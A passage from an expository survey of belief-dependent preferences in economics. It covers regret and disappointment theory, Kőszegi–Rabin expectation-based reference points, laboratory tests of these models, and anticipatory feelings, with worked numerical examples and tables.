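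The theory also predicts when the effect will disappear. Suppose one draw from 100 tickets settles both gambles, with tickets 1 to 25 winning the $3,000 and tickets 1 to 20 winning the $4,000. The sum is then 0.05 × 9 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.25, so she again prefers the $3,000. Each gamble has the same odds as before, and only the way the prizes line up has changed. Economists call this a juxtaposition effect and describe people whose choices show it as correlation-sensitive.

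Regret theory can also explain preference reversals, in which people choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one but put a higher price on the large one. Suppose the options are a 60% chance of 8, a 30% chance of 18, and 4 for certain, and the 18 wins only when the 8 also wins. If utility is money raised to the power 0.8 and Q(d) = d|d|, a person prefers the chance of 8 to the chance of 18, the chance of 18 to the certain 4, and the certain 4 to the chance of 8. She therefore values the gamble she rejects at more than 4 and the one she chooses at less than 4. The theory can also explain why people buy both insurance and lottery tickets, and why they violate expected utility's independence axiom, under which mixing the same prospect into both options in the same proportion should not change the choice. *Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet* (2023) shows that the condition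 on Q behind these predictions is separate from a person's attitude to risk, which depends on the shape of u.

### Juxtaposition and event-splitting

Most of the evidence against expected utility came from experiments that could not distinguish between its rival theories, so Loomes and Sugden (1987), in *Testing for Regret and Disappointment in Choice under Uncertainty*, designed one to test regret and disappointment directly. In this and other early experiments, changing which payoffs the options gave in the same state of the world seemed to shift choices as regret theory predicts.

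In 1993 Chris Starmer and Sugden found a flaw. One of their tasks, which Loewenfeld (2024), in *Essays on correlation-sensitivity in economic decision-making*, reproduces, offers a 45% chance of 11 or a 55% chance of 7. The prizes can either never coincide or overlap as much as possible:

| Layout | Columns a subject would see (payoff of each gamble) |
|---|---|
| Separate | 45%: 11 against 0. 55%: 0 against 7 |
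| Overlapping | 45%: 11 against 7. 10%: 0 against 7. 45%: 0 against 0 |

Regret theory predicts that some people will choose the option paying 11 in the separate layout and the one paying 7 in the overlapping layout, where the 11 is ahead by only 4 instead of 11. But the 7 appears in two columns of the overlapping layout and only one of the separate layout. People tend to give more weight to a payoff that appears more often in the table, even if its total probability is the same. Starmer and Sugden called this event-splitting. When they kept the columns the same and changed only how the payoffs lined up, the juxtaposition effect was much smaller and no longer statistically significant.

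This result is weaker evidence against regret theory than it looks, because a subject who never switches may still care about regret. A person with Q(d) = d|d| would choose the 11 in both layouts, since the sums are 27.5 and 2.3. Only someone with a more steeply convex Q, such as d³, would switch. Starmer and Sugden saw a tendency in the predicted direction and thought other problems might show it more clearly.

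The confound came back two decades later with salience theory, which Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer proposed in 2012. The theory assumes that large gaps between payoffs in the same state attract attention, and it makes the same predictions as regret theory in choices between two options. Several experiments reported support for it. *Salience or event-splitting?* (Loewenfeld and Zheng, 2025) reran some of the tasks with 296 students in Beijing. In one, subjects chose between 120 for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of 125, a 66% chance of 120 and a 1% chance of nothing. They also chose between a 34% chance of 120 and a 33% chance of 125, which is the same problem with the shared 66% chance of 120 removed. Choosing the certain 120 in the first problem and the chance of 125 in the second is the Allais paradox, a violation of the independence axiom. Salience theory and regret theory both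 predict this pattern when the gambles are statistically independent and rule it out when the prizes overlap as much as possible.

For half the subjects, the number of columns changed with the layout, as in the earlier experiments. The other half always saw five columns. For them, moving from overlapping to independent gambles changed the frequency of the Allais pattern by +11, −1 and −14 percentage points in three versions of the problem, or about −1 on average. Event-splitting raised it by 34 points on average.

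### Looking for cycles

Other experimenters looked for cycles directly. In 1991, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden found them with triples such as a chance of 8, a chance of 18 and a certain 4. The cycles ran more often in the direction regret theory predicts than in reverse. Critics replied that ordinary mistakes could explain the pattern. Someone who answered all three questions by tossing a coin would produce a cycle one time in four.

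In 2015, Baillon and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by tailoring the test to each subject. They first measured the shape of each person's Q, using a series of choices in which each answer determined the next question, and found that it was convex for most people. They then gave each subject triples that should have produced a cycle given that person's Q. Simulations suggested they were almost certain to detect the cycles if the theory was right, but they found no systematic cycles. The measurements may have been wrong because, as Loewenfeld points out, subjects could earn more by overstating their answers early in the series, which would make Q look convex.

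He and Zheng avoided these difficulties by collapsing the cycle into a single choice. In one version, the two options each pay 73, 64 or 20 with equal probability:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option X | 73 | 64 | 20 |
| Option Y | 20 | 73 | 64 |

X's payoff is 53 higher in one state and 9 and 44 lower in the others. Anyone whose Q is even slightly convex must prefer X, because the options are otherwise identical. Someone who considers only each option's own odds is indifferent and should choose X about half the time.

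Across tasks of this kind, 289 students in a laboratory chose the option like X 48.1% of the time. In two online experiments with a broader group, the figures were 45.1% and 39.0%. The deviations from 50% are statistically significant online and borderline in the laboratory, and all go against regret theory. Some psychologists think regret affects behaviour only when people learn immediately how their choice turned out, but giving subjects this feedback made no difference.

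Loewenfeld and Zheng also tested how much people would give up for this preference by making one option plainly better, with a small bonus added to each of its payoffs. Subjects chose the worse option 15.2% of the time when the better one was like Y and 27.1% of the time when it was like X. Loewenfeld and Zheng then sorted the subjects of the second online experiment by their pattern of choices. About half ignored how the payoffs lined up, 17% consistently favoured the option that came out ahead in more states, 21% leaned weakly that way, and 13% seemed to choose at random. No group behaved as regret theory predicts. The journal version, *Uncovering Correlation Sensitivity in Decision Making Under Risk* (2026), reaches the same conclusion.

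The reason for the preference is less clear. Q might be concave, so that several small advantages outweigh one large one, or people might simply pick the option more likely to beat the other. Loewenfeld and Zheng (2024), in *Correlation sensitivity*, registered a further experiment to separate these explanations. Part of the effect comes from how subjects read the table. When Loewenfeld and Zheng rearranged the display so that both options always paid the same amount, but the columns still showed 73 above 20, subjects chose the option that resembled X 46.1% of the time.

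These experiments are strong evidence against a convex Q, and without convexity regret theory explains none of the anomalies. They are weaker evidence against regret itself, because if people feel regret in proportion to what they missed, Q is a straight line and regret has no effect on any of these choices. Proportional regret can still change behaviour when people don't learn what they missed.

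### When regret depends on beliefs

In the 1982 theory of regret, the chooser finds out which state occurred. She then knows what she got and what she missed, so her regret depends only on the outcome. If she doesn't find out, her regret also depends on what she believes she missed.

Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Lin (2026), in *Regret in Games*, cover both cases with one formula. If a player knows her own payoff at the end, her utility is

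u = π − θ · φ(M − π)

Here M is the most she could have earned on average with any of her strategies, given her beliefs at the end of play. The function φ is increasing and zero at zero, and regret is linear if φ(x) = x. The formula extends one that Battigalli and Dufwenberg gave in 2009 for two-player games in which players see each other's moves.

Suppose Ann can take $1 or a gamble that pays $2 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise. Her regret is linear, with θ = 2.

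| | Utility of the certain $1 | Expected utility of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| She learns the gamble's result either way | 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2 | 1.2 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.4 |
| She learns it only if she gambles | 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6 | 1.2 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.4 |

If she will learn the result either way, taking the $1 means a 60% chance of finding out that the gamble would have paid $2, so she gambles at any θ. If the result stays hidden when she takes the $1, she can only compare the $1 with the gamble's average payoff of $1.20, so her regret is $0.20. She then takes the $1 whenever θ is above 1. A concave utility of money could also make her take the $1, but it would do so whether or not she would learn the result.

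A person who sees a random result may still not know what she missed. An investor who stayed out of a stock can look up its price and know what she would have earned. A gambler who went home instead of entering a casino can toss a coin there, but she won't learn how her bet would have turned out. Battigalli and colleagues show that a theorist modeling regret therefore has to specify whether the random outcome would have been the same after a different choice, a detail that most theories can ignore.

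In a game, a player often doesn't learn what another player would have done. Suppose Ann can stay out and get $1, or enter a game in which Bob and Cleo's choices give her $0, $1 or $2. If she stays out, Bob and Cleo never choose. Her regret is θ if she is sure they would have given her $2, and zero if she is sure they would have given her nothing. Everyone ends up with the same money in both cases, so the difference in regret comes only from her beliefs.

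Regret can affect the choices of people who don't feel it themselves. An agency has offered Bob a job, and he asks for more time because he may get a better offer elsewhere. If the agency refuses, he must accept or reject the job without knowing whether the better offer would have come. The agency most wants him to accept now, but would rather give him more time than have him reject the job. If he is sure to learn later about the offer he missed and his regret is strong enough, he will reject the job when refused more time, so the agency grants his request. If he will never learn, he will accept the job even without more time, so the agency refuses.

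Regret can make one person's best choice depend on another's, even when neither affects the other's monetary payoff. In a game from *Ignorance is Bliss* (2021), by Cerrone, Feri and Neary, two people each choose between a certain payoff and the same gamble, and both see the result if either gambles. Suppose the certain payoff is $1, the gamble pays $2.20 half the time, and θ = 1. By the formula in *Regret in Games*, gambling is worth 0.6 whatever the other person does. Taking the $1 is worth 0.9 if the other person also takes it, since the result stays hidden, but only 0.4 if the other person gambles. Each therefore wants to do what the other does. To test this, Cerrone, Feri and Neary first identified regret-averse subjects, then compared how they and other subjects responded to a partner.

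Battigalli and colleagues prove that linear regret has no effect on behaviour if what a player learns about the others does not depend on her own choice, as when everyone moves at once and sees everything afterwards. For example, two firms are deciding whether to enter a market worth $1. Entry costs $0.75, and if both enter they split the market. In equilibrium each enters with a probability of 50%, with or without regret. If a coin toss instead gives the whole market to one of them when both enter, a firm that stayed out cannot know whether it would have won. With θ = 1 for both chief executives, the probability of entry then falls to about 44%.

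The formula treats every missed dollar alike, whether or not the player could have known better. Sugden wrote in 1985 that regret may also depend on how much people blame themselves for their decision. Vravosinos models this idea in *Regret blame and division of responsibility in games*.

### Auctions

In a first-price auction, each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays what she bid. The winner may regret paying more than she needed to, and a loser may regret missing the item at a price she would gladly have paid. The seller can influence both kinds of regret by deciding which bids to reveal afterwards. In standard theory, revealing bids after a one-off auction does not affect bidding.

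Suppose an item is worth $10 to Ann, who thinks her rival is equally likely to bid $2 or $6. She can bid $2 or $6 and wins ties. Either bid earns her $4 on average. If the seller reveals all the bids, each also carries an average regret of $2. Half the time, a bid of $6 wins when $2 would have been enough, and half the time a bid of $2 loses when $6 would have won. If the seller hides losing bids, she learns nothing about her rival's bid by winning with $6. She believes that bidding $2 would also have earned $4 on average, so she has no regret. A bid of $2 still carries an average regret of $2, because she sees the winning bid when she loses. She therefore bids $6. Battigalli and colleagues prove more generally that, for given beliefs about the rival, hiding losing bids never lowers a bidder's best bid and can raise it. By a similar argument, hiding the winning bid makes bidding less aggressive.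 Earlier theorists got such results by assuming that a winner who doesn't see the losing bids feels no regret.

Auction experiments only partly agree on how feedback affects bids. Filiz-Ozbay and Ozbay reported in 2007 that bidders in one-off auctions bid significantly more if they knew that losers would learn the winning bid, but that promising to tell the winner the second-highest bid made no significant difference. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok found in 2008 that feedback about missed chances to win raised bids and feedback about overpaying lowered them. In 2015, however, Katuščák, Michelucci and Zajíček repeated the comparison in one-off auctions and found that feedback had no systematic effect on bids.

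## Disappointment and losses measured against expectations

Someone who had no choice to make has nothing to regret, but she can still be disappointed if she gets less than she expected. Battigalli and Dufwenberg give the example of a poker player who will win a million dollars unless her opponent draws one of a few cards. He draws one, and she is bitterly disappointed. Most people don't win a million dollars on any given day either, but they didn't expect to, so they aren't disappointed.

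Disappointment depends on what a person expected, which is not part of the outcome. So, unlike with regret, her utility depends on her beliefs even when she chooses alone and sees everything afterwards.

### A sure thing or a bet

Battigalli and Dufwenberg give a simple formula for the motive that Bell modelled in 1985 and Loomes and Sugden in 1986:

u = π − θ · max(E[π] − π, 0)

where E[π] is the average payoff the player expected at the start, given her beliefs and her own plan. The guilt formula contains the same term, except that the person who falls short of her expectations there is somebody else.

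Suppose a woman with θ = 2 can take $0.60 for certain or bet on a coin toss that pays $2 or nothing. The bet pays $1 on average, so she would bet if she cared only about money. If she planned to take the sure thing, she expects $0.60, and taking it gives her a utility of 0.6. If she bets after all, half the time she gets nothing, $0.60 less than she expected, so her expected utility is 1 − 2 × ½ × 0.6 = 0.4.

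If she planned to bet, she expects $1. Betting leaves her $1 short of that half the time, so it is worth 1 − 2 × ½ × 1 = 0. Switching to the sure $0.60 leaves her $0.40 short, so it is worth 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = −0.2.

| | Utility of taking $0.60 | Expected utility of betting |
|---|---|---|
| She planned to take the $0.60 | **0.6** | 0.4 |
| She planned to bet | −0.2 | **0** |

Whichever plan she has made, she does best to carry it out, so both plans are rational. This is an example of own-plan dependence, because her plan sets her expectation, and her expectation changes what each action is worth. In a standard decision problem, two different plans can both be optimal only if they are equally good. Here the sure thing is worth 0.6 and the bet is worth 0, but a woman who plans to take the bet would still be worse off if she switched. With θ = 2, both plans are rational if the sure amount is between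 $0.50 and about $0.67. Above that range, only the sure thing is a rational plan, and below it, only the bet is.

A person can also be unable to follow the plan she likes best. Suppose the sure amount is $0.40. If she could commit to taking it, her utility would be 0.4. But if she expected $0.40 and was free to bet, betting would give her a utility of 0.6, so she would bet. Knowing this, she can only plan to bet, and betting when she expects to bet gives her a utility of 0. She would be better off without the option to bet.

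A small change to the formula can leave her with no definite plan that is rational. Suppose she doesn't mind falling short by up to an amount k, so that the term becomes max(E[π] − π − k, 0). Let k and the sure amount both be $0.50 and let θ be 4. If she plans to take the sure thing, losing the bet would leave her $0.50 short, which she doesn't mind. The bet is then worth 1 and the sure thing 0.5, so she bets. If she plans to bet, she expects $1. The bet is now worth 1 − 4 × ½ × 0.5 = 0, while the sure thing, which leaves her $0.50 short, is worth 0.5, so she takes the sure thing. Neither plan is rational, because each makes her prefer the other action. The only rational plan is to choose each action with probability ½. She then expects $0.75, and both actions are worth 0.5.

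Bell, Loomes and Sugden also modelled elation, the pleasure of getting more than one expected. We can add it to the formula as φ · max(π − E[π], 0). For someone who carries out her plan and judges the odds correctly, the average shortfall equals the average excess, and both are half a dollar in the coin toss. If φ equals θ, elation therefore cancels disappointment and the bet is worth its average payoff to her. She dislikes the risk only if θ is larger than φ, meaning that she feels disappointment more strongly than elation.

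### Refusing a better lottery

The models of 1985 and 1986 differ from the one above only in assuming that a person's expectation adjusts to what she actually chooses. She therefore compares getting the sure thing when she expects it with taking the bet when she expects to take it. In the example with $0.60, the sure thing is worth 0.6 to her and the bet is worth 0, so she takes the sure thing.

This assumption removes the multiple plans but creates another difficulty. If she can choose between $10 for certain and a ticket that is equally likely to pay $10 or $20, she shouldn't refuse the ticket, because it can't pay less than $10. But with the ticket she expects $15 and falls $5 short half the time. If θ is 3, the ticket is worth 15 − 3 × ½ × 5 = 7.5 to her, so she prefers the $10, as she does whenever θ is above 2. Decision theorists call this a violation of first-order stochastic dominance,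 the principle that a person shouldn't turn down a lottery that gives her at least as good a chance of reaching every amount.

In 1991 Faruk Gul proposed a theory of disappointment aversion that avoids the problem by changing what counts as disappointing. Any prize worth less to a person than the lottery itself disappoints her. If utility equals money, the value V of a lottery solves

V = average payoff − β · (average shortfall below V)

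where β is the strength of her disappointment aversion. V appears on both sides because it is also the yardstick. For the ticket with β = 3, the solution is V = 12, since 15 − 3 × ½ × (12 − 10) = 12. She accepts the ticket, as she would for any β. If it were worth less than $10 to her, neither prize would disappoint her, there would be nothing to subtract, and it would be worth $15, which is a contradiction. She can still be very averse to risk. At β = 2, the coin toss for $2 is worth $0.50 to her, so she would take the sure $0.60.

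### Expectations as the reference point

The most widely used model of this kind builds on prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979. In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and mind a loss more than they enjoy a gain of the same size. Economists usually assumed that the reference point was the status quo. Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, proposed that the reference point is what the person recently expected to happen.

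Kőszegi and Rabin argued that measuring losses against expectations fits everyday cases better than measuring them against what a person already has. An employee who expected a salary of $60,000 and gets $50,000 feels a loss, although $50,000 is a large addition to her existing wealth. A person who misses a concert she expected to attend feels worse than one who never expected to go, although neither has lost anything she owned.

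In their model, a person who gets c when she expected r has the utility

u(c | r) = m(c) + μ(m(c) − m(r))

Here m is ordinary utility, which Kőszegi and Rabin call consumption utility. The function μ (mu) converts the gap between what she got and what she expected into a feeling of gain or loss. In its simplest form, μ is ηz for a gain of size z and −ηλz for a loss of that size. The weight η (eta) measures how much gains and losses matter compared with consumption utility, and λ (lambda) measures loss aversion. If λ is 2, a loss hurts twice as much as an equal gain pleases. Someone who swaps a mug for money feels the loss of the mug and the gain of the money separately.

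In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, a person who is uncertain what she will get compares the result with each outcome she thought possible, weighted by its probability, rather than with their average. Suppose she was equally likely to get $0 or $100 and ends up with $50. The disappointment formula gives zero, since she got the average. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, the $50 is a gain compared with $0 and a loss compared with $100. With η = 1 and λ = 2, her gain-loss utility is ½ × 50 − ½ × 2 × 50 = −25.

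### Three kinds of equilibrium

A reference point based on expectations needs a rule for what people expect. Kőszegi and Rabin assume that people predict their own behaviour correctly. Let U(F | G) be the expected utility of getting lottery F when she expected lottery G. When she knows in advance which options she will have, the model offers three ways to predict her choice:

- F is a personal equilibrium if U(F | F) is at least U(F′ | F) for every other option F′. Given that she expects F, she is willing to choose it.
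- F is a preferred personal equilibrium if it is the personal equilibrium with the highest U(F | F). She picks the best of the plans she would carry out.
- F is a choice-acclimating personal equilibrium if U(F | F) is at least U(F′ | F′) for every other option F′. Her expectations adjust to whatever she chooses.

In lecture slides on the model, Sarver (2024) describes personal equilibrium as "making plans you will actually follow" and the choice-acclimating version as the special case of full commitment. Battigalli and Dufwenberg point out that a personal equilibrium corresponds to a rational plan in their theory. Kőszegi and Rabin had noticed the resemblance to psychological games but could not fit their model into the 1989 theory, which left out a player's own plan.

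The choice between $0.60 and the coin toss for $2 shows how much the concept matters. With η = 1 and λ = 2, the utilities are:

| | Utility of taking $0.60 | Expected utility of betting |
|---|---|---|
| She expects the $0.60 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| She expects to bet | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Betting is the only personal equilibrium, and therefore also the preferred one, because she would bet no matter what she expected. The choice-acclimating version, from Kőszegi and Rabin's 2007 paper on risk, compares 0.6 with 0.5 and predicts that she will take the sure thing. It suits a decision made well before the uncertainty is resolved, such as buying insurance, when she has time to get used to what she has chosen. The other two concepts suit a decision at the last moment, when her expectations are already fixed. A 2009 paper extended the model to consumption over time and predicted that people would rather get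 uncertain news all at once than in pieces.

The choice-acclimating version has the same weakness as the models of 1985 and 1986. If η is 1 and λ is above 3, a person would rather have nothing for certain than an even chance of winning money.

### Buying shoes

Kőszegi and Rabin apply their model to a woman shopping for shoes. Suppose the shoes are worth $60 to her, with η = 1 and λ = 2, and she knows in advance that they cost $75. If she expected to buy them, buying gives her 60 − 75 = −15. Not buying saves her $75 but loses her the shoes she expected to have, giving her 75 − 2 × 60 = −45, so she buys. If she expected not to buy, buying gives her −15 + 60 − 2 × 75 = −105 and not buying gives her 0, so she doesn't buy. Both plans are personal equilibria, meaning she would carry out either one if she expected to, and this is true at any price from $40 to $90. At $75, the preferred personal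 equilibrium is not to buy, since 0 is better than −15. Kőszegi and Rabin prove that when nothing is uncertain, a person who follows her preferred personal equilibrium always acts as if gains and losses did not matter.

Uncertain prices change this. Suppose she thinks the shoes will almost certainly be either free or far more expensive than she would ever pay, but she finds a price in between. She will pay at most $40 plus $20 times the probability she gave to free shoes, which is $42 if that probability was 10% and $58 if it was 90%. The more confident she was of getting the shoes, the more it hurts to go without them. Kőszegi and Rabin call this the attachment effect.

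A comparison effect works in the other direction. If she was sure she would pay $30, she will pay up to $70 when the price turns out higher. If she was sure the shoes would be free, she will pay only up to $60, because every dollar feels like a loss. Lowering the price she expects can therefore make her less willing to buy at a high price, which standard demand theory rules out. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest that this is a danger for car dealers who promise a very low price and raise it once the customer is attached to the car.

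The model also applies to taxi drivers who choose their own hours. Some studies found that New York drivers tend to stop earlier after a good morning, as if they were aiming for a daily target. In the model, the target is what the driver expected to earn. An unexpectedly good morning makes him more likely to go home. If he expected a good day, his target is higher, and he is more likely to go to work and to keep driving.

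The model doesn't specify which expectations count, so a theorist must decide, and Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge that this takes judgement. For example, a shopper who has thought about buying shoes for weeks arrives with expectations she formed earlier, while one who first considers buying them when she sees the price tag has only expectations based on that price.

### Effort experiments

Expectations are hard to observe outside the laboratory, so Abeler, Falk and colleagues (2011), in *Reference Points and Effort Provision*, created them in an experiment. Students in Bonn counted the zeros in tables of zeros and ones for 20 cents a table, and could stop whenever they liked within an hour. Before starting, each student chose one of two closed envelopes, which they opened only after they stopped. With one envelope, the student was paid whatever they had earned by counting, and with the other,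 a fixed sum. The fixed sum was 3 euros for 60 students and 7 euros for another 60.

A student who cares only about money and effort should ignore the fixed sum, because each extra table adds 20 cents with probability one half, or 10 cents on average, regardless of that sum. In the choice-acclimating version with η = 1 and λ = 2, another table is worth 15 cents while earnings are below the fixed sum, because it narrows the gap between the two possible payments. Above the fixed sum, another table widens the gap and is worth only 5 cents. A higher fixed sum should therefore make people work longer, and many should stop exactly when their earnings match it.

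| | Fixed sum of 3 euros | Fixed sum of 7 euros |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings when stopping | 7.37 euros | 9.22 euros |
| Average time worked | 31.7 minutes | 38.1 minutes |
| Stopped at exactly 3 euros | 15.0% | 1.7% |
| Stopped at exactly 7 euros | 3.3% | 16.7% |

Abeler and colleagues then checked whether students had stopped at 3 euros only because the instructions kept mentioning the number. In one version, the cards offered "5 euros plus acquired earnings" or "8 euros", so the number 3 never appeared, but stopping at 3 euros still made the two payments equal. About as many students stopped there as before (13.3%). In another version, students received their earnings for certain and had an even chance of an extra 3 euros. The number was as prominent as in the original instructions, but stopping at 3 euros no longer protected anyone from a loss, and only 3.3% stopped there. Students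 who were more loss-averse in a separate set of small gambles also stopped closer to the fixed sum.

David Gill and Victoria Prowse tested disappointment in a tournament, in work published in 2011 and 2012. One subject scored points by moving sliders on a computer screen, and a second subject saw that score before taking her turn. Each point she scored raised her chance of winning the prize by the same amount, so her rival's score should not have affected her effort if she cared only about money and the work involved.

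Disappointment gives her a reason to respond to her rival's score. Suppose the prize is $10, θ = 1, and her expectations adjust to her effort. A better chance of winning raises her hopes but makes defeat less likely, so her average disappointment, 10P(1 − P), is greatest when her chance of winning, P, is one half. Raising her chance from 40% to 41% is therefore worth about 8 cents to her, while raising it from 60% to 61% is worth about 12 cents. She should work less against a rival who has scored well, and Gill and Prowse found that subjects did. They also reported that winners felt elated and losers disappointed, and that disappointment was the stronger emotion.

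### Exchange experiments

Other experiments used the endowment effect, the tendency to value an item more once one has it. If the effect comes from expecting to keep the item, it should weaken when people expect to lose it. Kőszegi and Rabin thought this might explain why experienced sports card dealers show little of the effect, since they buy cards to sell them.

In *Expectations as Endowments*, Ericson and Fuster (2011) gave subjects an item and varied the probability that they would be allowed to trade it. Subjects less likely to be allowed to trade were more likely to choose to keep their item. In a second experiment, subjects with a high chance of getting an item valued it 20% to 30% more than those with a low chance.

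Later results were less favourable. Ori Heffetz and John List (2014) also varied subjects' chances of keeping an item they had been given, and found that this had little effect on their choices, although being given the item did affect them. Goette, Harms and Sprenger (2014), in *Randomizing Endowments*, told people that they might have to exchange their item whatever they decided. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, raising the probability of a forced exchange should make people more willing to exchange, and could eliminate or even reverse the endowment effect, but the experiments did not find this.

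Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in Economics*, repeated 18 experiments from two leading journals, including those of Abeler and colleagues and of Ericson and Fuster. Their samples gave each replication at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. Eleven of the 18 replications succeeded, but neither of these two did. Ericson and Fuster's result narrowly missed statistical significance, and Abeler and colleagues' missed it by more. Effects across the 18 studies averaged about two thirds of their original size, so a real but smaller effect could easily have gone undetected.

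### Loss-averse and gain-seeking people

All these tests assumed that everyone is loss-averse. *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence* (Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is why the results conflict. Some people are gain-seeking (λ below 1), so a gain pleases them more than an equal loss hurts. The model predicts that they will respond to expectations in the opposite way from loss-averse people, so a mixed group may show no effect on average. To check this, Campos-Mercade and colleagues measured each subject's λ before testing the effect of expectations.

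In their effort experiment, 500 subjects in San Diego first said how many lines of blurred Greek text they would transcribe at 30 different rates of pay. Some rates were certain, such as 20 cents a line, and others uncertain, such as an even chance of 10 or 30 cents. Loss-averse people should do less work when pay is uncertain, and gain-seeking people more. Among the 453 subjects whose answers allowed an estimate, 71% were loss-averse and 29% gain-seeking, and the average λ was 1.65.

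The subjects then chose how much to do when there was a 50% chance that they would get 20 cents a line. Otherwise they would get either $20 or nothing, however much they did. In the low-expectation condition, the chance of the $20 was 5% and the chance of nothing was 45%, and in the high-expectation condition these were reversed. The model implies these values for one more line:

| | Low expectations | High expectations |
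|---|---|---|
| Money only (λ = 1) | 10 cents | 10 cents |
| Loss-averse (λ = 2) | 6 cents | 14 cents |
| Gain-seeking (λ = 0.5) | 12 cents | 8 cents |

On average, subjects did about 26% more work in the high-expectation condition, close to the 25% that Abeler and colleagues found. The increase was larger for subjects with a higher λ, as predicted, although the correlation was only 0.18. Gain-seeking subjects were predicted to do less work in that condition, but they did slightly more. A separate estimate of λ from choices between gambles was almost unrelated to the estimate from work (a correlation of 0.09) and did not predict who would respond to the higher expectation. This conflicts with Abeler and colleagues' finding that choices between gambles predicted when students would stop.

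The exchange experiment, with 1,024 subjects in Bonn, provides more direct evidence on the conflicting results. Campos-Mercade and colleagues estimated λ from how much subjects said they liked an item they had been given compared with an alternative. They then gave each subject one of two new items and the option to swap it for the other. In one condition, the choice was final. In the other, subjects who chose to keep their item had a 50% chance of being forced to swap, so they did not know which item they would end up with, while those who chose to swap were certain to get the alternative. The choice-acclimating version predicts that a person with λ = 2 would try to keep her item only if she valued it at least three times as much as the alternative. A person with λ = 0.5 would do so even if she valued it only 60% as much.

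On average, the chance of a forced swap made no difference to subjects' willingness to swap, the same kind of null result that had counted against the model. But it made gain-seeking subjects less willing and strongly loss-averse subjects more willing. Each extra point of λ, the loss-aversion coefficient, raised the effect by about 22 percentage points. If expectations had not affected the reference point, the effect should have been zero for everyone.

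These results support the claim that expectations help set people's reference points, but they support the full model much less strongly. The effect of a forced swap changed sign at a λ of about 1.5, rather than at 1, as the model predicts. When subjects' choices were final, only 38% swapped, although the items had been handed out at random. The choice-acclimating version predicts no endowment effect here, but personal equilibrium allows one. The λ estimates and the forced-swap condition together accounted for only about 2% of the variation in who swapped. Campos-Mercade and colleagues accept that the status quo, attention and other influences probably matter too.

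The results also do not justify assuming that a typical person is loss-averse. According to a 2024 study by Jonathan Chapman and colleagues, about 22% of subjects in earlier laboratory experiments were gain-seeking, but the share in the general population may be as high as 59%. If so, making pay less certain would lead many employees to work more, whereas a model that assumes everyone is loss-averse predicts they would work less.

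## Fear, anxiety and hope about the future

People feel disappointment after an event, but they also have feelings about it while they wait, such as dread before a medical result or pleasure in the weeks before a holiday. Economists call these anticipatory feelings. They depend on beliefs because a person who is waiting can react only to what she expects. A model of them needs at least two periods, one for the waiting and one for the event. A person who foresees these feelings may act to avoid or prolong them.

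### Paying for peace of mind

Andrew Caplin and John Leahy proposed the standard model in 2001 and called it psychological expected utility. They built on David Kreps and Evan Porteus's 1978 work on people who care when they learn the outcome of a lottery. In standard expected utility theory, a draw tonight and the same draw in a year are equally good if the prize arrives on the same date and the ticket holder can't use the news in the meantime. In Caplin and Leahy's model, a person gets utility from her state of mind while she waits, as well as from what she eventually receives, and she maximises the expected total.

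Battigalli and Dufwenberg restate one of their examples, which we can write as

u = θ_E · E[π] − θ_V · V[π] + v(π)

E[π] and V[π] are the mean and variance of her payoff, given her beliefs after she has acted but before she learns the outcome. The first term is the pleasure of looking forward to money, and the second is anxiety. The last term, v(π), is the ordinary utility of the money when she receives it. If her payoff also depends on something she will do later, her own plan affects how anxious she is.

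This changes what she will pay for safe and risky assets. Suppose v(π) is 0.9π, so a dollar next year is worth 90 cents to her now. A bond will pay $100 for certain. A share will pay $80 or $140 with equal probability, with a mean of $110 and a variance of 900. Let θ_E be 0.05 and θ_V be 0.01, and suppose she has no other income next year.

| | Most she would pay for the bond | Return on the bond | Most she would pay for the share | Average return on the share |
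|---|---|---|---|---|
| No anticipatory feelings | $90 | 11.1% | $99 | 11.1% |
| With anticipatory feelings | $95 | 5.3% | $95.50 | 15.2% |

Both changes are in the direction needed to explain two old puzzles in finance. Safe assets have returned less than standard models imply (the risk-free rate puzzle), and shares have outperformed bonds by more than ordinary risk aversion can easily explain (the equity premium puzzle). Battigalli and Dufwenberg describe the buyer of safe assets as "paying for his peace of mind".

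A concave utility of money would also make her pay less for the share, so prices alone can't establish that she is anxious. But if she learned the share's payoff the moment she bought it, she would have no anxious year ahead of her and would pay $104.50. An investor who is only risk-averse, and can't use the news, would pay the same whether she learned the payoff immediately or a year later.

### Refusing a free test

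Anticipatory feelings can also make a person turn down information that costs nothing. Let p be the probability she gives to bad news, such as having a disease, and let f(p) be how she feels now. Without a test she feels f(p). An accurate test gives her bad news with probability p and good news otherwise, so on average she will feel

p · f(1) + (1 − p) · f(0)

This is the height, at p, of the straight line from f(0) to f(1). If f is concave, its curve lies above the line, so the test makes her feel worse on average. If f is convex, the curve lies below the line, so the test makes her feel better on average.

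| Probability of bad news | Average feeling after a test | No test, f = −100p² (concave) | No test, f = −100√p (convex) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −10 | −1 | −31.6 |
| 50% | −50 | −25 | −70.7 |
| 90% | −90 | −81 | −94.9 |

The first person hardly notices a 10% risk, but going from a 90% risk to certainty lowers her utility by 19. She avoids the test at every level of risk. The second is already miserable at a 10% risk and wants to take the test.

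The anxious investor is of the second type. The variance of a loss is largest when its probability is one half and zero when she is certain either way. Disliking variance therefore makes f convex, and she would take the test. To avoid it, she would need a different sort of fear, in which being certain of a bad outcome is much worse than suspecting it.

In standard expected utility, a person choosing alone never refuses free information. Suppose she must decide whether to retire early. Retiring when she is healthy would cost her 60, and so would working on when she is ill. At p = ½, either choice costs her 30 on average if she doesn't know, and nothing if she does. In general,

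Σ p(s) · max_a u(a, s) ≥ max_a Σ p(s) · u(a, s)

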